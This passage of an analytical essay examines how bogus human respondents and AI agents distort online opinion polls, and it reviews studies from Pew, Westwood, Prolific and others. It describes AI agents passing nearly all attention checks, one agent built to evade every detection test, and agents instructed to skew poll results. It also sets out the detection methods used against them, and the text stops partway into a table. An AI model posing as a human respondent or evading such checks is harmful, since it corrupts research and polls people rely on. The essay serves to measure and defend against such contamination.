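An earlier false alarm concerned Holocaust denial, a view that hardly anyone holds. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The figure went viral amid arguments over campus protests about Israel, as Sides (2024) describes in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*.

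In January 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its own randomly recruited panel five of the opt-in poll's questions, with the same wording and format. The Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, as did 3% of every other age group. Answers about abortion also differed between the two surveys. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said that abortion should always be illegal or should be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in the Center's survey.

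The Center concluded that many bogus respondents had probably claimed to be under 30. This is an inference, because nobody has published a list of the false accounts in that poll like the one YouGov's investigators compiled for the churchgoing survey. If every bogus respondent agreed with the Holocaust statement, about 18% of the supposed young adults would have to be bogus to raise the share agreeing from 3% to 20%. If only half of the bogus respondents agreed, the figure would be 36%. Those figures are high but not absurd, which gives the inference some support. In an experiment in February 2022, the Center asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said that they were. The true share is close to zero, so at least about 12% of those answers were false.

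The abortion result is harder to explain. Even if every bogus respondent chose one of the two restrictive answers, contamination would have to reach 32% to move the share from 23% to 48%. If they split evenly between the restrictive and permissive answers, it would have to reach an implausible 93%. So either the bogus respondents heavily favored the restrictive answers, or something else contributed. Chance may have played a part, since the margin of error around 48% would be about seven points in a group of 200 respondents. The genuine young people who join opt-in panels may also hold different views from those who don't. Contamination probably explains most of the Holocaust result, but the abortion result may have had several causes.

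Adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults. If a third of the respondents who claimed to be that young were bogus, and nearly all the bogus respondents claimed to be in that age group, bogus respondents would make up only 6% or 7% of the whole sample. A pollster who looked at the overall rate might consider it tolerable.

The question's agree-or-disagree format made it easy for bogus respondents to inflate the result. The Center notes that people with no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they are offered, and it would not have used this format on this subject. Both surveys used the same wording, so it can't explain the gap between them, but the format distorts results more in a sample with many people who agree with everything.

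Sides disagreed with the many readers who concluded that opt-in polls are worthless. He argued that YouGov is one of the better firms using opt-in samples, and that opt-in polls came closer than probability polls to the result of the 2020 presidential election. Sides uses YouGov's data in his own research, so he is not a detached observer, but the election record is a fair point. He advised caution about any single finding that depends on a small subgroup and a controversial topic. The churchgoing survey, also run by YouGov, later failed in much the same way, and a small subgroup was again central.

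Some differences between the generations remained after the correction. In the Center's own survey, young adults were less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist. Rejecting the original story entirely would have meant dismissing this real difference of opinion too.

### How bogus respondents answer

Q varies by question, but researchers have found patterns in how human fraudsters answer. The best known is a preference for "yes" and for approval. Kennedy and colleagues flagged 4% to 7% of respondents in their opt-in and crowdsourced samples as bogus, compared with 1% in two panels recruited from random addresses. Seven of their questions let respondents approve of something or somebody, including the Russian president Vladimir Putin, the German chancellor Angela Merkel and, twice, Donald Trump. About 4% of the crowdsourced respondents approved every time, as did 1%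 to 3% of those in the opt-in panels. Such people still chose the favourable answer when the researchers shuffled the order, so they were choosing it deliberately rather than clicking whatever came first.

Even after excluding respondents who approved of everything, 42% of the people who took the survey more than once reported a favourable view of Putin, compared with about 9% of Americans in high-quality polls. Kennedy and colleagues suspect that many of these respondents thought they were doing market research, where clients like to hear praise. Some typed "Great product" in reply to questions about politics. Others were asked what leaders in Washington should get done and answered with copied biographies of George Washington, apparently after pasting the question into a search engine.

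Pew Research Center's later study, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, found the same habit by counting combinations of answers that almost nobody could truthfully give. It compared three opt-in samples with three probability panels and checked both against government data. Only 0.1% of American adults had received at least three of these four benefits in the previous year: food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of respondents said they had. On 16 yes-or-no questions covering a wider range of subjects, an average of 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" at least ten times, compared with 1% in the probability panels. Someone clicking at random would reach ten about 23% of the time, so random clicking alone could explain the 8% only if about a third of respondents were doing it. The Center attributes the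 result to a sizeable group of respondents who tend to say "yes" whatever the question.

Bogus respondents also misstate who they are, and the errors are concentrated in particular groups. In the Pew Research Center comparison, the opt-in estimates for people aged 18 to 29 missed the government benchmarks by 11.2 percentage points on average, about four times the error for people aged 65 and over. The average error was 10.8 points for Hispanic adults and 5.8 for non-Hispanic White adults. Implausible "yes" answers were also more common in the groups with larger errors. Of the supposed young adults, 15% said "yes" ten times or more, as did 19% of the supposed Hispanic adults and less than 1% of the oldest group. In Pew's submarine experiment, 24% of those claiming to be Hispanic also claimed to have a submarine licence, compared with 2% of everyone else.

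One plausible reason fraudulent respondents give false answers is to qualify for surveys that pay. Survey companies often screen people out after a few questions, and a fraudster who has learned that young or Hispanic respondents are in demand may claim to be both. Fraudsters may also answer "yes" when asked if they have ever vaped, because they expect a "no" to exclude them from a survey of people who vape. YouGov gives much the same explanation for people who falsely claim to belong to hard-to-reach groups.

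Another possible explanation is the layout of the questionnaire. Kennedy and colleagues asked about Hispanic identity in a separate yes-or-no question, so anyone clicking at random would say yes about half the time. In the later comparison, respondents chose their year of birth from a menu that began with the most recent years, so reporting an age of 70 took more scrolling than reporting an age of 20. Both explanations could be true. The distinction affects what a researcher should do next, because a new menu might move lazy respondents into another age group but would do little to deter someone pretending to be young to get paid.

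Bogus respondents' habit of saying "yes" also accounts for the many false findings about rare views and behaviour. A few indiscriminate "yes" answers are enough to outnumber the genuine ones, even if bogus respondents have no special liking for extreme positions. Pew Research Center lists several overestimates that studies have traced to these respondents, including the shares of Americans who swallowed bleach to protect themselves from COVID-19, who believed the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, and who supported political violence. Litman's team investigated the bleach claims, and Westwood and colleagues investigated support for violence in 2022.

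Of these, political violence is the closest to a question of value and the hardest to check. A researcher can ask someone who claims to have drunk bleach what happened, how much they drank and whether they misread the question, but there is no comparable fact to check when someone falsely says that violence is justified. The false answer looks the same as a sincere one unless something else about the respondent shows that it is false. Common quality checks often miss these respondents. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, 84% of the bogus respondents passed an attention check, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

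## What AI respondents answer

A language model rarely makes the mistakes that expose bogus respondents. Westwood ran an AI agent, built on OpenAI's o4-mini model, through 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, and it passed 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon or to have been elected president. An agent like this would not have produced the false claims about submarine licences, and probably not the apparent Holocaust denial. Its answers differ from people's in other ways, which depend largely on its instructions. An operator can give the model only the question, give it a persona (a description of the person it should answer as), or tell it to favour one side.

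### No instructions

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, notes that a model's repeated answers to the same prompt hardly vary. A thousand accounts that run one model with no persona could therefore submit nearly identical answers. Q would be close to 100% for the model's usual answer and close to zero for the rest. If 30% of genuine respondents also gave that answer, a contamination share of 5% would raise its share in the survey by about 3.5 percentage points.

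*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) cites work by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that models' answers cluster tightly but that the direction of the error changes from topic to topic. This makes a model's most common answer hard to predict, and researchers can't correct a whole questionnaire by subtracting one standard "AI slant".

Models reliably avoid some answers, even when given a persona. Westwood gave the agent the Need for Chaos scale, which measures the wish to tear down the social order. Its average was 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so nearly every persona rejected nearly every item. It never endorsed two of the items, probably because of its safety training. Its answers varied more when no stigma was involved, with a standard deviation of 1.33 on a five-point scale of how much people enjoy thinking. A small change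 to the prompt removed the aversion to chaos, but an operator who only wants to get paid has no reason to make that change. AI respondents will probably understate hostile and unpopular views, which bogus human respondents tend to overstate.

### A persona

For the main tests, Westwood drew 300 personas at random, with traits such as age, race, education and state in roughly the proportions of the American population. Asked to name the country's main military rival, 86.3% said China and the rest said Russia. In the experiment on military strikes described earlier, fewer than 1% of the agent's answers were "neither favor nor oppose", compared with more than 20% of the human ones. Personas seem to push answers towards whatever is typical of such a person, which is not always the middle of the scale, where the AI answers clustered in the earlier five-point illustration. For example, 94% of personas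 over 65 said they owned their home, while none of those under 30 did.

Westwood did not give the same questionnaire to a large human sample. Better evidence about Q comes from researchers who deliberately generate whole survey samples, often hoping to replace human respondents. They compare a model's answers with those from a real survey, which measures the gap between Q and P directly.

On some questions, the totals from AI respondents are close to those from people. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, gave models the profiles of 1,482 people who had answered a Chilean probability survey in 2024. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick performed about equally well, and accuracy on questions about trust in institutions exceeded 90%. But results varied widely between questions, and high accuracy is easier to reach when most people give the same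 answer.

Other studies found larger errors:

- Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE answer as about 8,000 personas each. The questions concerned the use of digital services, and the models' totals missed those of a national survey by 14 to 19 points on average.
- Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer, on questions from Pew Research Center's panel. Across six totals, the errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 points.
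- Ivetta and colleagues compared six models with the World Values Survey in four countries, on 15 questions about economic and democratic values and living conditions. In 94.4% of the 90 comparisons, the model's average differed significantly from the human one. The average of just 16 randomly chosen people was closer to the truth than the models' answers more than 86% of the time.

These errors would rule out replacing a survey with a model, but they affect a mostly human sample much less. If 5% of respondents are synthetic, a 19-point gap between Q and P biases a total by just under one point.

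The method of asking also affects how closely models match human answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and on the World Values Survey in 63 countries. It scored the distance between the human and model distributions from 0 (identical) to 1. When a model stated a probability for every answer to the American questions, the distance was 0.01 to 0.02. When it had to choose one answer, the distance was 0.06 to 0.09 on the American questions and 0.23 to 0.38 on the World Values Survey. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports a similar contrast on questions from an American election survey. Models that estimated a whole distribution came close to the human spread, and represented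 it better than models that answered as single individuals. On questions where people largely agreed, however, the single-individual answers were the better prediction overall, even though they showed no variation.

A survey form accepts one set of answers per respondent, so an AI agent contaminating the survey must use the less accurate method. The more favourable results in this literature are therefore a poor guide to Q.

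### Lost answers and exaggerated groups

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared the spread of model and human answers in four datasets. The typical standard deviation of the models' answers was 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.99 times that of the human answers. The first figure comes from GPT-4.1, whose average answers correlated fairly well with the human averages (0.77). If such a model supplied a tenth of a sample and matched the human average, the sample's standard deviation would fall by only about 3%.

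The loss is more serious when an answer disappears altogether. Doudkin, of the company Minds AI Labs, asked several models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to tick every option that applied to each of up to 500 personas. In 66 of 128 combinations of model and option, no persona ticked the option. Some of the missing answers were common among real people. Immigration was a leading concern for 23% of Germans, but with two of the three models, no persona named it. If a tenth of a German sample came from those two models, the measured share would fall from 23% to 20.7%. Doudkin's personas had only four traits, and more detailed ones might restore some of the missing answers.

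*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports that models gave rare options too much weight when they simulated the distribution of answers in a survey of security experts. Doudkin found that no option was left at zero when models gave a probability for each one. Models seem able to predict that some people hold a minority view, yet still never choose that view when they answer as one person.

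In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked for similar failures using a 2010 Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. Because the experiment was unpublished, models were unlikely to have seen its results in training. The models reproduced the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. But their distribution of quantities bought matched the human one no better than a baseline that ignored the conditions.

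Models tend to exaggerate differences between groups. In Chen and colleagues' American data, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The models also inflated gaps between demographic groups two- to fourfold. If two groups of real respondents differ by 10 points and such a model produces a tenth of each group's answers, the formula for differences gives an observed gap of 11 to 13 points. If humans clicking at random produced that tenth instead, the gap would shrink to 9.

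The exaggeration differs between models. Kim and Cho found that Gemini's errors followed a stereotype about age, while EXAONE's looked more like a general tendency to agree. Q therefore depends on which models the operators use, and could change when they switch models.

A model can also estimate a total accurately but make serious errors in how answers combine. Wu and Xiao's model estimated that 61% of Americans saw men and women as similar in workplace abilities, close to the survey's 63%. But among men who described themselves as having traditional values, it predicted 16%, compared with 56% in the survey. The model greatly overstated how consistent a person's views are. When it generated a respondent's answers one at a time, reversing the order of two questions also changed how often the answers occurred together. An agent that keeps its earlier answers in memory could have the same problem.

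Ahn and colleagues found a related gap in a group of people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Roughly 61% of the variation around the average answer persisted, and most of that reflected people's views on particular questions rather than a general habit of answering high or low. The models captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation. A researcher studying how values combine within individuals would learn little from such AI respondents, even if every total were correct.

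Some of these results come from older models. The Chilean study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Westwood's o4-mini dates from 2025. The spread of 0.99 came from GPT-3, the oldest model, on only four political questions. Newer models don't clearly do better. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted individual differences less well than GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues found that the more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. Further training on human answers raised GPT-4.1's spread to 93% of the human level but worsened its predictions of individuals' particular views. An operator could therefore make Q look more human without making the answers more informative.

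### Orders to favour a side

A single instruction can override both the model's default answers and its persona. When Westwood told the agent to give answers favourable to the Republican Party, the share of its personas choosing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. With the opposite instruction, it fell to 1%. Yet between 23% and 27% of the personas called themselves Republicans in all three conditions. An instruction never to answer negatively about China cut the share naming China as the main military rival from 86.3% to 11.7%.

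The gap between Q and P is then nearly as large as it can be. In a tied two-candidate race, agents with the pro-Republican instruction would create a lead of almost two points if they made up 2% of the sample. Adding 10 to 52 answers from such agents would have changed the leader in Westwood's 2024 polls, and adding 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

Westwood never ran the agent in a live panel and generated most of its answers without using a survey website. In the polling calculation, Westwood assumes that the fake answers get into the poll. An attacker would first have to create accounts and receive invitations, as Westwood acknowledges, and polls that recruit from random addresses are probably immune.

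Researchers dispute how many such agents are already in panels, and there is very little evidence about what they answer. Zhang and colleagues tested seven online platforms and found that respondents who failed the AI checks gave the use of AI in surveys an average ethical rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. This is consistent with AI respondents answering differently, but some of those who failed may have been people who use AI and sincerely see nothing wrong with it.

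### People who write with AI

When a real person uses a chatbot to help answer an open-ended question, the answer takes on some features of the model's writing. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compares human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers generated by a language model. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that the human answers also contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A study that relied on AI-written answers would therefore underestimate prejudice.

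These comparisons use answers that a model wrote in full, but many people want only partial help. Zhang, Xu and Alvero also surveyed about 800 Prolific workers, and the most common reason for using AI was difficulty expressing their thoughts. Men, Republicans, Black respondents and graduates were more likely to report using it, so any flattening of answers would affect some groups more than others.

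AI can change the content of open answers as well as their tone. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a survey about how drone operators should handle people's data. AI-generated answers typically mentioned four themes and human answers only one, yet the AI answers were more similar to each other. 29.6% of the human answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 11.1% of the AI answers. A researcher who counted themes in data that included AI answers would overestimate how many concerns people have and underestimate how often they ask for deletion.

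AI writing assistance can also make an unchanged opinion look more extreme. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions and write a paragraph defending their view. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's rating, notes or own text. The writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-written judged the AI versions 4.5 points more politically extreme on a 100-point scale. The writers had recorded their opinions before the AI wrote anything, so the difference came from the writing. Researchers who infer people's positions from AI-assisted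 text would also judge them to be more extreme.

A smaller experiment found a shift in the other direction. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Prolific workers write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Only 27 people used it heavily, and because they chose to, they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

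The two results are compatible if the model's output depends on whether the prompt states the writer's opinion. Röttger and colleagues always supplied one, and the models' text expressed it forcefully. Many of Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users may have left the choice of position to the model, which produced hedged text. If so, AI help would make committed people look more extreme and undecided people look more neutral, and the net effect on a sample would be hard to predict.

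Writing with AI can also change what people think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, gave some of their 1,506 participants a writing assistant that produced arguments for or against social media. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position in two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The issues included the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

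The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so ordinary chatbots may have weaker effects. Under the earlier distinction, the writer's answer to the later survey counts as an unaided view, unlike the text written with the assistant.

### Bogus humans and AI agents in the same sample

A panel can contain both bogus humans and AI agents. The table compares findings on bogus respondents, from Kennedy and colleagues and later from Pew Research Center, with results for models with personas. The approval figures come from different years, so only the broad contrast matters.

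| | Bogus humans | AI agents with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an attention check | 84% | 99.8% |
| Approve of President Trump | 78% | 34% |
| Claim impossible or very rare experiences | Often | Almost never |
| Endorse extreme or unpopular statements | Too often | Too rarely |
| Claimed age and ethnicity | Disproportionately young and Hispanic | Whatever the operator assigns |

The contrast does not always hold, since EXAONE also tended to agree too much and an operator can instruct an agent to give any answer. When it does hold, the two errors can partly cancel. On the earlier five-point question, 30% of genuine respondents strongly agree, 30% strongly disagree and the average is exactly neutral. Suppose a tenth of the sample now consists of AI answers clustered in the middle, as before, and another tenth of answers from bogus respondents who all strongly agree. Strong opinions then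 make up 58% of the answers, close to the true 60%, and the variance is 2.48 instead of 2.6, so a researcher who checked only the spread would see little wrong. But 34% now strongly agree and 24% strongly disagree, so an evenly divided public appears to lean clearly toward agreement.

The errors from AI agents and bogus respondents cancel much less on rare views. If 2% of genuine respondents hold a view, agents making up a tenth of the sample can lower the measured share by at most a tenth, or 0.2 points, even if they never express the view. Bogus respondents making up 4% of the sample would raise it by 1.9 points if half of them agreed.

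Agents can also make contamination harder to notice. Questions about impossible experiences, such as having been to space, catch people who say "yes" to everything but miss agents that answer truthfully. If operators replaced their human workers with agents, the false claims would disappear and the data would seem to improve, even though the contamination share had not changed. In the earlier example about stealing, 7% contamination raised support from 2% to 5.4%. If agents that never agreed replaced those bogus respondents, measured support would drop to 1.9%, which could easily be mistaken for a change in public morals.

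## How much of an online panel is AI

Researchers disagree about how much of ε comes from AI, and published figures for online surveys range from less than 0.1% to 84%. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. For instance, the share of workers who have ever asked a chatbot for help can be dozens of times larger than the share of surveys in which they did so.

### What workers' chat histories show

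Most estimates rely on people's own reports or on software that infers AI use from typing and wording. Sehgal and colleagues looked at the chats themselves. They contacted 767 Prolific workers who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study and asked them to upload their Prolific records as well. The 408 who supplied usable records all used ChatGPT at least weekly, and had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

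The researchers matched the two sets of records by time to see whether workers had sent ChatGPT a message between the start and finish of each Prolific submission. They had in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76% of all submissions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then classified whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the content requested in the study. It found such content in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of all submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author classified 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model's classification on 88. Even if ChatGPT had supplied content in every overlapping submission, the rate would be only 1.76%, so the model's mistakes can't have lowered the estimate by much.

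Yet 68% of the same workers had received AI help at least once. Both figures can be true because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. If each submission had an independent 0.1% chance of involving AI help, 83% of workers would have used it at least once.

The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, made 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions, about 217 each. The other workers who used ChatGPT averaged about ten assisted submissions each. Without the 21, the overall rate of assistance would have been 0.40%. The published figures imply that even these 21 used ChatGPT for only 5% or 6% of their submissions.

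Workers who used AI had little risk of losing payment. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the chat contained study instructions that banned AI, and researchers paid for all 60. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not check. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, but it did not increase over the three years.

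ChatGPT supplied something subjective in 55% of assisted submissions, or about 0.55% of all submissions. These are the most relevant figures for research on values. The rate among opinion surveys may be higher, since many of the 712,930 submissions presumably went to studies that asked for no opinions. If half went to studies that did, the rate among those would be 1.1%. The rate for any single question would be lower, because workers tended to consult ChatGPT about particular answers.

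These results cover one platform, one chatbot and a group of volunteers. About three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not collect those chats. If the other services supplied as much help as ChatGPT, the total would be about 2%. The study also included only weekly ChatGPT users, which raises the estimate. In the researchers' separate survey, about 63% of Prolific workers used ChatGPT weekly. If the rest never sought AI help and took as many studies, the rate across the platform would be about 0.6%.

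Volunteer bias is the harder problem. Workers who cheat a lot may not want to share their chats, and only 767 of the 2,884 who qualified for the earlier study donated a chat history. But they donated months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, and those who refused this second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, so it is less likely that the heaviest cheats dropped out at the second stage.

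### What workers say about themselves

Sehgal and colleagues also asked 504 other Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Some people might deny it out of embarrassment or fear of losing work, so another 1,996 took part in a *list experiment*. Each worker in a list experiment sees a short list of statements and reports how many are true, but not which ones. Some see only ordinary statements, and others see the same list with the sensitive one added. If the first group averages 1.50 true statements and the second averages 1.64, the sensitive statement must be true of about 14% of people. The actual estimate was 14.2%, with a confidence interval of 9.7% to 18.7%. The difference between this estimate and the 11.3% from the direct question could easily be chance.

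Both figures look too low compared with the chat histories. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly and 68% of weekly users have had help from it, then at least 43% of all workers have had help. The workers who donated histories may have been unusually heavy users, but forgetting probably also explains some of the gap. Someone who asked ChatGPT about one question two years ago may not remember it, or may not think of it as using AI to complete a study. A list experiment can't correct for forgetting, because it only removes the embarrassment of admitting AI use.

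Other surveys of workers give higher figures. About a third of the roughly 800 Prolific workers that Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed had used AI on open-ended questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. In a pilot for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 27% of Prolific respondents reported using AI in their work on the platform, though only for minor changes to their wording. None of these percentages can be used as ε, which is a share of the answers in one sample, because they count people who have ever used AI.

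### Accounts that software runs

Fully autonomous respondents seem to be much rarer than people who use a chatbot while answering. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Its main test was Prolific's automated check of the respondent's browser environment. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the samples and about 16% of the 400 from Mechanical Turk. A revised version of the paper gives 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% for every other platform.

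Even on Mechanical Turk, few of the flagged responses may have come from language models. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which is typical of old scripted bots. AI agents given the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure.

Before using the check, Prolific tested it on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, and it classified all of them correctly. With only 124 people in the test, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. The field results set a tighter limit, because false alarms can't have exceeded 1% where the check flagged fewer than 1% of responses. It is harder to estimate how many agents the check missed, because the 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, each run 25 times. Detecting one agent 25 times is little evidence that the check would detect a different agent built to evade it.

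Zhang and colleagues commissioned an AI agent whose designer knew all their detection tests and could practise on the survey, and they never caught it. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, against about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Anyone using it to earn survey fees would lose money, but someone trying to sway a poll might accept the loss.

The same researchers' results for seven platforms look far worse than Gordon and colleagues'. The share of respondents who failed at least one of their five best tests was 6% on Prolific, 9% on Verasight, 11% on CloudResearch Connect, 12% on Cint, 14% on Clickworker, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. But 2.4% of the people they tested in person also failed. If the same fraction of genuine respondents fail online, and every AI respondent fails, the AI share is

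(observed failure rate − 2.4%) ÷ (100% − 2.4%)

which gives 3.7% for Prolific and about 18% for Qualtrics. The Prolific figure rests on 12 failures among 200 people, and its difference from the in-person group could be chance.

The correction also assumes that people behave as honestly at home as they do in front of a research assistant. The tests checked typing patterns and hid instructions in invisible text, so they could detect people who pasted in answers or copied whole questions into a chatbot, as well as programs working alone. Gordon and colleagues' browser check detects only automation. The two measures could therefore give 1% and 10% for the same platform and both be correct.

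CloudResearch, which runs two of those seven sources, reports that autonomous AI agents make up an even smaller share of its traffic, less than 0.1% (Robinson, *The Bots Have Arrived*). Most were crude, but a handful were sophisticated and expensive. CloudResearch sells both survey samples and fraud detection, and it can count only the agents it catches, so the figure is best treated as a minimum.

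### Written answers and pasted text

Studies that ask people to write find much more AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked at the end whether the person had used AI. They suspected AI use if the person admitted it, copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or pasted at least once for every open question. By these rules, they suspected 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the Mechanical Turk group of using AI on a written answer.

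The Prolific figure represents four people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin counted one person in 50 as using AI in a ten-minute version, and nobody in a version that asked people not to use it. They could not confirm any of the cases, and they counted someone who used a chatbot to tidy up grammar the same as someone who had it write the whole answer.

The Mechanical Turk result is too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't mean that AI supplied 84% of the answers. Across both platforms, only 67% of the suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots passed the same check easily. The researchers suspect that these people used AI for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, much of the contamination in the rating scales came from careless people rather than AI. About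 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that a few operators each ran several accounts.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate in a larger group on Prolific. Asher and colleagues recorded keystrokes from 928 people in three studies in mid-2025 and compared them with the final text. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed in the survey, despite measures to deter this. The text may have come from a chatbot, a web page or another person.

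The mix of tasks could explain much of the gap between that 9% and the 1% in the chat histories. ChatGPT helped with a free-form answer in about 0.57% of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined, but those submissions include studies that required no writing. If one study in ten had asked for substantial writing, the rate within those studies would have been 5.7%. Help from other chatbots would raise it further.

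The widely quoted 45% from Rilla and colleagues is much weaker evidence. In their pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. In their introduction, they describe up to 45% of submissions as evidently shaped by AI, but when they report the pilot they call only some of the answers obviously AI-written. Copying alone is weak evidence of AI use, since people also copy text to look up a word or keep a draft. In the main study they blocked pasting, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste anyway. Only 1.6% followed an instruction in hidden white text to include the word "hazelnut". Rilla and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration of the problem, not as new findings.

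### The dispute in PNAS

The best-known argument about ε began after Westwood showed in *PNAS* (2025) that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues replied in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (2026) that the danger might extend to experiments that measure reaction times. They had tested 39 participants on Prolific and found several whose reaction times looked more like simulated data than typical human data. But they had no confirmed bots or verified humans for comparison, and any group of 39 people will include some who look unusual. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, a response to their letter, argues that unusual reaction times do not imply bots.

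Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied to the letter with their own data, describing AI contamination of surveys as "real and substantial" in the title of their reply. They examined typing speed and pasting on one platform and estimated the rate of AI assistance at 4.4%.

Rothschild and colleagues dispute that estimate. They say Westwood's side conflates AI-assisted people with autonomous agents, which is a strong objection to how the 4.4% has been used. Typing and pasting can't show whether a person was present, so we can't tell from the figure whether agents like Westwood's have entered any panel.

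Their claim that established methods of discouraging AI use would have lowered the rate seems less persuasive. Many researchers don't use those methods, so a rate measured without them describes the data those researchers collect. The methods also don't always work, since Asher and colleagues found a rate of 9% even with them in place. Xu and Malkin's drop from four suspected users to none after a polite request is encouraging but could be chance.

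Their remaining objection was that Westwood has not released the agent's code and that the questionnaire and analysis behind the 4.4% are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether that figure reflects AI use or a quirk of the method. *PNAS* rejected the critique in May 2026, and the submitted version is online.

Similar complaints apply to the other side. Prolific funded the 13-sample study, and two of its authors, including Gordon, work for the company. Gordon also helped write the critique of Westwood, as did Rothschild, a former adviser to Prolific. The company has a financial interest in a low count. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, cites the study and advertises a guarantee to pay customers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had invited him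 to collaborate on the study and he had declined. He pointed to the company's financial stake and said nobody could verify the results because Prolific had not given outside researchers access to its detector.

In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invited Westwood to run the agent against Prolific's checks. A public test of that kind would be useful because it would show whether the detector can catch one sophisticated agent, though not how many others are already answering surveys.

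Westwood is right that the study can't be checked properly, but the low estimate for Prolific doesn't depend on that study. Sehgal and colleagues declared no competing interests and used no Prolific detector. Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, found fewer failures on Prolific than on any other platform. Gordon and colleagues' results were also favorable to Prolific's competitors, nearly all of which had 1% or less, and a company trying only to win customers might have preferred a different result. As an estimate of how often people on Prolific write with AI, 4.4% is unremarkable, since it lies between the rate in the chat histories and the rates from studies of written answers.

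### Sorting the figures

| Source | Platform | What the rate counts | Rate |
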